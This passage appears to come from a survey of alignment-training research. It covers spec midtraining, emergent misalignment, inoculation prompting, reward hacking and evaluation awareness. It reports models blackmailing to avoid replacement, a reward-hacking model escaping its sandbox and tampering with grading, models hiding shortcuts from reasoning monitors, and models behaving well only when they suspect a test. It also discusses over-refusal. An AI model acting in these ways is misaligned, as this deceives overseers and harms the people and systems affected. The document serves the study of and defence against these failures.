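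The three versions ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared on other tests. In realistic chats, both document-trained versions did as well as the third version or better, so training on documents about misbehaving AIs seemed to help about as much as training on documents about good ones. On tests with tools, such as impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

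Blackmail was one of two exceptions among the chat tests. On that test, the version that had read about good AIs behaved better than the one that had read about bad ones. Anthropic's most detailed results on documents are also for blackmail, which may be easier to shift with documents than most other behaviour. But Anthropic also found gains on its broader automated assessment, and its method differs from OpenAI's in at least two ways that could matter. Its documents describe the principles of a particular character, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Nobody has yet varied these two things separately.

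### Model spec midtraining

Documents and demonstrations can also divide the work between them, with the documents supplying the reasons and the demonstrations showing the conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this arrangement in May 2026. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a behaviour specification that gives the intended values and the reasons for them.
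2. Have a model write a varied collection of documents that discuss the specification.
3. Train a base model on these documents, after pretraining and before it learns to be an assistant.
4. Train it on demonstrations of conduct that fits the specification.

In the clearest illustration, the researchers wrote two specifications that recommend the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justifies the choice by affordability and the other by a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents, without the cheese chats, generalised less well.

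So the chats alone didn't determine what the model learned from them. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should shift belief between two explanations, gives a rough idea of why. If $A$ and $B$ are two values that might explain the demonstrations $d_1$ to $d_n$, and the demonstrations are independent, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(B \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)}.$$

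Someone who likes cheap food and someone who likes American food are about equally likely to choose cream cheese over Brie. Each fraction in the product is then about 1, so a thousand such choices leave the odds where they started. The documents change $P(A)/P(B)$, the odds before the model has seen any demonstration. Training a network isn't Bayesian inference, but the formula suggests that a few demonstrations favouring $B$ could outweigh the documents. Suppose the documents set the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of $A$, a probability of 90%. One demonstration that $B$ explains ten times better would reduce this to 47%, and a second like it would reduce it to 8%.

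#### Results on agents

Li and colleagues then tried the method on harmful self-preservation. In their tests, a model runs a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification they wrote explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user and involved no tools.

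Training on the documents and then the demonstrations cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these rates. For comparison, the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, which uses demonstrations that include written reasoning about the specification, reached 48% and 14%. Training on the documents first beat this method on both models even when the demonstrations contained no written reasoning. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour and would rather not train on that reasoning directly.

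The format of the tests was new to the models, but Li and colleagues wrote the specification about the same temptations that the tests contain. The results therefore show that principles learned from documents can carry over from chat to tool use. They don't show that the models would behave better when facing temptations the specification doesn't cover.

The advantage also depends on how many demonstrations a developer has. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents helped at every size tested. On Qwen2.5-32B, they let a developer reach a similar misalignment rate with about a fortieth of the demonstrations (2,000 instead of 80,000). On Qwen3-32B, they reduced the number needed about 60-fold for demonstrations without written reasoning, but only 10-fold for those with it. As the number of demonstrations with reasoning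 approached 80,000, misalignment on Qwen3-32B was close to zero with or without the documents. Either enough reasoned demonstrations make the documents unnecessary, or the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues ran this experiment only once per setting and call for harder tests.

### Rules or judgement

If a specification's reasons affect what a model learns, the balance between reasons and rules matters. Developers have mostly chosen that balance by philosophical argument. According to Li and colleagues, disagreement about it accounts for some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution.

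*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of daily conversations, and says that Anthropic therefore wants Claude to have "good judgment and sound values". A model that knows why it shouldn't invent a citation can work out that it shouldn't invent a witness either, but it can't work this out from the rule about citations alone. Unexplained rules are also easy to read narrowly, and when two rules conflict, as some in the Model Spec do, a model needs to know their purpose to decide which should give way.

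The case for rules is at least as practical. An explicit rule settles at least the cases it covers, whereas values such as honesty or care are vague enough to permit almost anything in an unfamiliar situation. Graders and outside auditors can check whether a model followed a rule much more easily than whether it judged well. Some requirements, such as the $5,000 warning rule in the customer-software experiment, are arbitrary, so a model can't derive them from good character. Judgement can also go wrong in ways that look like careful thought. Claude Opus 4 and related models reasoned their way to blackmail by calling it an ethical grey area, and a firm rule against threatening anyone would have left less room for that argument.

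To investigate the dispute, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, one added the reasons for each rule, and one split each rule into enough subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. They put each specification through the same process, with equal amounts of documents and demonstrations. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the rules alone. The table shows how often the models reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful action, which the researchers call *policy misuse*.

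| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This favours adding reasons to rules, at least for preventing rationalisation. Every version contained the five rules, so the experiment did not test whether a developer could do without them. Subrules also helped, so models do not learn only from explanations.

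Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a similar comparison and found little difference. They trained copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each on documents, demonstrations and graded tasks for one of three constitutions. All three constitutions contained rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations, plus preferences for certain cheeses and for America. The first gave no reasons, and in the second the reason to follow the rules was that the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from American interests. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

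All three versions learned their rules, and two could give the matching motive when asked why they had made a choice. But none did better than the original gpt-oss-20b on a test of blackmail-like scenarios, and the two without a value-based reason did somewhat worse. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. By the end, the three versions argued in their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The version with a value-based reason made such excuses about as often as the other two.

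This conflicts with the finding on policy misuse, but perhaps not by much. Rewarding a model for breaking a rule gives it a strong incentive to find excuses, and the tests by Li and colleagues had no such incentive. National interest is also a poor reason for avoiding harm. It doesn't explain what is wrong with harming someone, and it could support harm that nobody abroad would notice. Together, the findings suggest that giving a reason isn't enough, and that the reason has to bear on the cases the model will face. Small differences between the versions could also be due to chance, because there was only one training run per constitution.

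*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so that the model practises reasoning from whatever principles it is given. The tests use principles and subjects that were not in the training data. A model that does this well could serve developers who disagree about rules and judgement, but someone would have to supply the right constitution each time.

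### When later examples point the other way

The Bayesian formula suggests that a few examples could undo the work of many documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their invented world, a model assigns trading crews to jobs. It can follow a charter, whose rules for sharing out the work don't mention cost, or it can pick the cheapest crews. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

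When the charter and the lowest price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This repeats the cheese result on a much larger model. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, the documents were about saving money and 2% of the demonstrations favoured the charter. With those demonstrations, the model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

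The mechanism is probably the same as in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference, but here it works against the developer. A rate of 2% is plausible in real training, since Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its training environments.

The model's knowledge of the charter hardly changed. In ordinary chat, the version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it about equally. This is the recitation problem that Kutasov and colleagues had tried to rule out. Asking a model about a specification is therefore a poor test of whether the model acts on it.

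Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach a model rules that no demonstration shows. They demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and covered the other two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time after reading the charter documents and 19% of the time after reading unrelated text. For a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second invented setting, a dialect of the programming language Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell as training on the other rules continued.

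These experiments may underestimate how well principles generalise, because some of the rules they test can't be derived from a principle. For instance, the charter breaks ties between crews by registry rank, which a model could not work out from the charter's egalitarian purpose. A rule against blackmail might need less demonstration, because it follows from other things a model knows about ethics. The experiments tell us more about how documents teach a list of procedures than about how they teach a character.

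The type of later training also mattered. On another model from Google, training on the charter documents instead of unrelated text raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from demonstrations, but by only 8 when it learned from rewards without reasoning first. When it did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Even unrelated training can weaken a taught value. In an experiment with 3,000 documents about compassion for animals, the advantage over ordinary training was gone after 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

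Khursheed and colleagues' results were more mixed. Halfway through the training that rewarded harmful answers, their models gave such answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b, but by the end the rates were similar. Some other traits lasted better. After separate training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models still cheated about half as often as the original on simple writing tasks, which were unlike those they had been rewarded for. The effects of character training seem to last mainly where later rewards don't oppose them.

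### Evidence from released models

Most of these experiments used fairly small models and a few invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Anthropic has applied the methods to every released Claude model since Opus 4.5, so those models' record is also relevant. It includes the 2026 hacking incidents, which Anthropic attributes partly to biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Training on reasons should correct faults like these. The models might have behaved worse without this training, but no one has published a comparison with a version that didn't receive it.

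In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and a team that investigates misbehaviour sees more failures than successes. But the team has access to the released models and to how Anthropic trained them, which outside researchers lack. Its view is compatible with the drop from 22% to about 1% on three honeypots, because a method can generalise from advice to blackmail and still fail in a 30-hour hacking exercise. The team's judgement probably deserves more weight than the honeypot scores for predicting how a new model will behave in an unfamiliar kind of task.

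## Experiments with examples of bad behaviour

Developers who train a model to be honest about its sources collect many examples of invented citations. What the model learns from these examples depends on whether training rewards or penalises them. In a preference pair, an answer with fake references is the rejected response, so training makes it less likely. If the same answer is mistakenly included in the demonstrations, or a careless grader gives it full marks, training makes it more likely. Developers usually reward bad examples only by accident, but researchers also do it deliberately to see how far the effects spread.

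### Rejected responses and attack transcripts

A rejected response identifies something to avoid without showing what the model should do instead. Suppose a model answers the beehive question honestly 10% of the time, invents references 10% of the time and does something else 80% of the time. After training, these shares are 5%, 1% and 94%. Direct preference optimisation looks only at how the two responses in the pair have changed relative to each other:

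$$\beta\left[\log\frac{0.05}{0.10}-\log\frac{0.01}{0.10}\right]=1.61\,\beta.$$

This quantity started at zero, so the loss has fallen and the training appears to have worked, even though the model now gives the honest answer half as often as before.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a harmful case of this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The effect was strongest when the two responses in a pair were very similar, and removing such pairs helped.

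Many rejected responses come from *red-teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic released 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). A developer can write a safe response to the attacker's messages, use the model's bad response as the rejected half of a pair, or train a separate filter on the transcripts. A few transcripts may be enough to train a filter. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues took one successful example of each attack method, had a model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. Successful attacks became over 240 times rarer for those methods and over 15 times rarer for unfamiliar attacks. The approach is weaker against unfamiliar attacks because transcripts contain only what somebody has already tried.

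### Similar requests with different right answers

If a training set contains little besides refused harmful requests, a model can fit it by refusing anything that sounds alarming. This can cause *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests because they look like harmful ones. A *contrast pair* works against this by pairing two similar requests, only one of which should be refused. For example, one user wants three journal articles for a court filing, and another wants three made-up articles for a professor's bookshelf in a novel. The model should invent titles only for the novelist. SIGMA applies the same idea to permissions, using paired tasks that differ in a single fact.

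In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues showed how easily over-refusal arises. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to about 20,000 general ones. A few hundred, roughly 3% of the data, made the models much safer. With more, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse safe requests. It uses 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%.

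Models now rarely refuse XSTest's safe prompts. The Qwen model in the SIGMA experiments refused under 2% of them both before and after training. With only 250 safe prompts, the differences amount to one or two refusals, so XSTest no longer distinguishes good methods from slightly better ones.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI also trained models by judging the safety of their answers, instead of teaching them to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a dangerous answer gets a low reward however useful it is, and a refusal gets a higher one if it offers some safe help. Compared with training on refusals, this made models considerably more helpful, and safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Their remaining failures were also less severe.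 Some of the old trade-off between safety and helpfulness therefore came from making models either answer or refuse requests that allow a partial answer.

There is still a trade-off, though. SIGMA without its chapter on helpfulness and OpenAI's trait training both reduced misbehaviour, but the models also completed fewer harmless requests. Researchers therefore need to measure both misbehaviour and lost helpfulness to judge a method. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, for instance, measures unsafe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful.

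### Emergent misalignment

A model trained on bad examples can learn much more than the behaviour they show. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported its discovery in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant doesn't mention. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazis and the view that AIs should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

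The researchers used several controls to find out what had caused this:

- A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, so training on code alone wasn't responsible.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests complied more readily than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. The effect is therefore different from simply losing the habit of refusing.
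- In another version, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. Misalignment practically vanished.

The last control is the most informative because it changed only the request, not the assistant's responses. The model apparently generalised from the intention that the code implied. Secretly giving someone unsafe code is malicious, unlike giving it to a teacher who asked for it.

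Owain Evans, one of the researchers and the director of the research group TruthfulAI, gave his preferred explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In his view, a language model plays a character, the assistant, and fine-tuning changes what that character is like. A generally malicious person is easier to imagine than one who is malicious about Python code and kind about everything else. The second kind of person would be very odd, and pretraining text contains hardly anyone like that.

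Bayes' rule gives a rough illustration. Suppose a model starts with a 98.9% probability that the assistant is helpful, 1% that it is malicious in general, and 0.1% that it is malicious only about code. Suppose also that a helpful assistant leaves a serious flaw in 1% of its programs, and a malicious assistant of either kind does so in 80%. After three flawed programs, the probability that the assistant is malicious in general is 91%, and the probability that it is malicious only about code is 9%. Thousands more flawed programs would not change this ten-to-one ratio, because both kinds of malicious assistant produce them at the same rate.

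Some evidence from inside the models fits this account. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. According to Evans, OpenAI's model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

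In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why training doesn't find the narrow solution. They could produce a model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved well, but only by penalising it for changing on other subjects. The general solution fitted the bad advice with a smaller change to the model's parameters. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment. This supports the idea that broad bad behaviour is simpler to learn, but doesn't settle whether that is because the model learns a character. Evans says that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviour.

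#### Diluting the bad examples

Evans's team tried the obvious remedy of surrounding the bad examples with good ones. Most of the recipes in their training set were normal, but those with fish or seafood contained a harmful ingredient that the assistant didn't mention. The trained model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

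The good recipes ruled out a character who is malicious about everything, but not one who is malicious whenever the sea comes up, and the model learned something close to the second. The data concerned only ingredients, so a tester would have little reason to look for this broader behaviour. Evans calls it *conditional misalignment*. His team also found it after corrective training on good examples. The models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it.

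Removing the bad examples may not be enough either. In another of the team's experiments, the training set contained 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. Each fact was harmless and would have passed an audit on its own, but together they pointed to Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data.

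The team also asked a model with a preference for owls to write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even after the researchers filtered out numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Developers who train a model on another model's output could therefore pass on a fault that no reader would find in the text.

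### Telling the model that the bad behaviour belongs elsewhere

Sometimes developers can't remove the bad examples, perhaps because nobody can identify them all or because they also teach something useful. The security-class control suggests changing what the examples imply instead. In *inoculation prompting*, developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then drop that request when they use the model. In an October 2025 example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on software tests and asked for cheating in the prompts. The model did not learn to cheat. The request already explained the cheating, so the demonstrations were weaker evidence that the model was the sort of assistant that cheats.

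The prompt's wording then becomes part of what the model learns, and similar wording can bring the behaviour back. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a study published in September 2026, tried to avoid this by inventing a new token that no user would type. The token marks a "quarantine" mode. Since a new token means nothing to a model, the researchers had to teach its meaning first. They worked mainly with Nemotron 3 Super, a base model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters, in four steps:

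1. Train the base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text.
2. Train it on 200,000 normal conversations that don't mention the mode.
3. Train it on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous financial, medical or sports advice, with a system prompt that places the model in quarantine mode.
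4. Test it without the token.

In some versions of step 3, the bad advice was in German, in capital letters, in verse or in Shakespearean English. These styles stood in for useful behaviour a developer would want to keep. The model carried the styles over to other conversations but misbehaved much less than a model that had seen the same system prompts and none of the documents. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the other model, and its average rate across six tests of other misbehaviour was 17%, compared with 41%.

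Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, did even better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. It also preserved the capitals and the verse better. The new method had one advantage under reinforcement learning, when the researchers rewarded dangerous advice directly. When its documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour, it kept the misbehaviour near zero outside quarantine mode in every repeated run. Inoculation prompting and narrower sets of documents each failed in at least one run.

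Part of the benefit seems to have little to do with safety. Some of the control documents described a quarantine mode in which the AI relates every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaves as usual. After training on the bad advice, models given these documents also misbehaved less than the baseline, by an average of 9 percentage points for risky advice and 13 for the other tests. Simply learning that a special mode exists may encourage a model to keep what it learns in that mode separate. But these controls did not work under reinforcement learning.

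The method was also hard to tune. Adding documents helped up to 300 million tokens, but with 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice rose from 26% to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may start to learn the descriptions of misbehaving AIs without the condition attached to them. The same settings did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion.

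Quarantine mode was also not completely isolated. The table shows what happened when the researchers told the model in ordinary English, without the special token, that it was in a given mode.

| System prompt during the test | Risky advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant" | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
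| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| Model without the documents, no mode mentioned | 49% | 41% |

The word "quarantine" alone removed all of the benefit for risky advice and most of it for the other tests. None of these prompts had any effect before the training on bad advice, so the model had learned from that training to misbehave in many kinds of test-like settings. The Claude models in the 2026 hacking incidents took signs of the real internet for parts of a simulation. A model with that habit might mistake real use for one of the settings in which it learned to misbehave, even if nobody mentioned a mode.

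### Faulty environments as unintended bad examples

A training environment can teach bad behaviour even if it contains no examples of it. If the tests for a programming task accept a program that merely prints the expected output, the model will eventually write such a program, the grader will mark it as a success, and training will reinforce the cheating.

Anthropic had several problems of this kind in 2026. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments that did have one. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It removed the faulty ones, over 10% of those in use, and put them back only after repairing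 them.

The 10% figure probably understates the problem. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings, so some faulty environments stayed in training too long, and others were never detected. The figure also counts faulty environments, not how often models were rewarded for cheating in them. An environment where cheating is difficult might produce hardly any rewarded cheating, while one with an easy loophole could produce thousands of rewarded attempts.

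Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such faults in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a large Claude model on 80 real environments that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model escaped from its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems to find the answers to a task, interfered with its own grading, and gave dangerous advice when that seemed likely to satisfy a grader. It attacked one outside system even after describing that system as real. Its written reasoning put heavy emphasis on satisfying the grader. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

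The misbehaviour differed from the general malice that followed training on insecure code. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to protect itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the current task. They point out that it would have been very difficult to identify the model as misaligned using ordinary alignment tests.

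The comparison with the starting model doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's released models help separate the two, since they had a great deal of reinforcement learning in mostly sound environments and misbehaved less. But they also differ in other ways, so a better control would be a copy of the starting model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

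Other experiments have had mixed results. Evans describes an earlier Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated that work with open models and tools. Its models reliably learned to cheat and showed severe misalignment on some tests, but not consistently across all of them. How much misalignment follows from cheating may depend on the model, how the tasks present cheating, or which tests the researchers choose.

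### What a penalty leaves open

If rewarded cheating is a bad example, penalising it seems the natural correction. But a penalty can only apply to what a grader detects, and a model's written reasoning is often the easiest place to detect cheating. Google tried this by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

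| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that the model was taking more shortcuts, although anyone who monitored its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61% and that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were therefore still visible to a careful reader, but the model had stopped using many of the words that gave them away. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed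 roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A small calculation shows why such a penalty can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.6 on average and a shortcut earns 1. A penalty of 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut reduces an open shortcut to 0.5, below the honest attempt. A silent shortcut still earns 1, so the model does best by keeping quiet. Now suppose the grader also checks the solution itself and catches a silent shortcut with probability $d$. With a penalty of size $\lambda$, honesty pays better only if

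$$1-\lambda d<0.6,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda d>0.4.$$

With a penalty of 0.5, the grader would have to catch more than 80% of silent shortcuts. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 40%. Raising the penalty for mentioning a shortcut has no effect on silent shortcuts.

Even a penalty that isn't aimed at the reasoning can have this effect. Some runs in the experiment with open models used a common penalty for moving too far from the original model's word choices. The models in those runs learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the task. Reasoning usually takes up many more tokens than the cheating does, so changing only the final program was probably the easiest way to pass the grader while keeping the penalty small.

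During its 2026 clean-up, Anthropic found that several faulty settings had caused some of its runs to train on written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such accidents can make a model's alignment misleading to assess. Evaluators may miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it wasn't intentional. Later models could also inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the reasoning being readable, so the accidents undermine few of the report's stated conclusions.

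Penalising cheating also doesn't teach a model what to do when it can't complete a task honestly. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by continuing to try, asking for help, handing in a partial solution or reporting that the task is impossible. Developers have to reward the response they want, as Anthropic's alignment environments do when they reward a model for accepting failure. They then need to check that reward as carefully as any other. Anthropic discarded three days of training partly because of a reward meant to encourage honesty, which Mythos Preview had learned to earn by adding excessive disclaimers.

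## When training examples resemble the tests

Suppose a developer finds that its model invents citations when a client demands ten sources and the search engine returns only six. The developer might write a few thousand training examples in which the model hands in six sources and explains the shortfall. The model will then probably pass the original test. But the test was meant to stand for a much wider range of situations in which a model is under pressure and can't honestly deliver what was asked. A pass could now mean that the model has learned to be honest under pressure, or only that it has learned what to do about short reference lists.

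Training a model to fill a known gap makes it harder to test that gap fairly. This matters little for narrow faults. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on one particular jailbreak, for example, because the test then covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix. But they see blackmail as one symptom of a broader failure that could appear in many other forms.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the honeypot scenarios

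Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented dilemmas similar to the honeypot tests, which lowered its misalignment rate on those tests to as low as about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit that they had kept separate, where the difficult advice set did better. They call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

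Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released models, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, none of which was trained on them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the later models also had other improvements. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, since all the versions started from the same model.

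A test can also lose value even if nobody trains on it. Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypot scores to judge the many variants of their datasets, so those scores guided the work even when the training examples looked quite different from the test. Descriptions of a published test may also end up in a model's pretraining data. The researchers avoided this by experimenting on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, but newer models' pretraining data may include it.

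### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Training on invented dilemmas could plausibly increase it, because these dilemmas share features that real work seldom has, such as an inbox with both a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair. A model that is trained to behave well in thousands of them could learn either "don't blackmail people" or "behave well when the situation looks staged", since both rules fit every example.

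The second rule can greatly improve test results. For example, a model might blackmail someone in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured blackmail rate is 10%. If training raises recognition to 95%, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the model's behaviour in real situations does not change.

Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fortune (2025) reports that the model wrote "I think you're testing me" during a test of political sycophancy, which the evaluators themselves called "somewhat clumsy", and asked them to be honest about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model was its first to include tests of a model's internal activity. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger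 during training and became active when the model read the emails in a blackmail scenario. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising the test had prevented some misbehaviour, although suppressing internal activity may also disturb a model in other ways.

Anthropic decided not to publish Haiku 4.5's full results on its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Its explanation, quoted by Willison, was that the model had shown clear awareness of being tested in all three, and that the suite consisted of many similar variants of these three core scenarios. A model that passes every variant may therefore have passed only three independent tests, and its failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

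Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the model also did better in parts of the evaluation that it had no way to tell apart from real use.

Anthropic also argues, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, that a model in an outlandish real situation is safer if it doubts the situation than if it plays along with something harmful. That is true when doubt makes the model stop, but in the 2026 hacking incidents, some Claude models decided that real systems were part of a simulation and attacked them.

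Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 covers monitoring for remarks about tests and another attempt to suppress the related internal patterns. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested but didn't always put it into words, so counting the model's remarks underestimates this awareness. The company introduced more detailed measurements of it.

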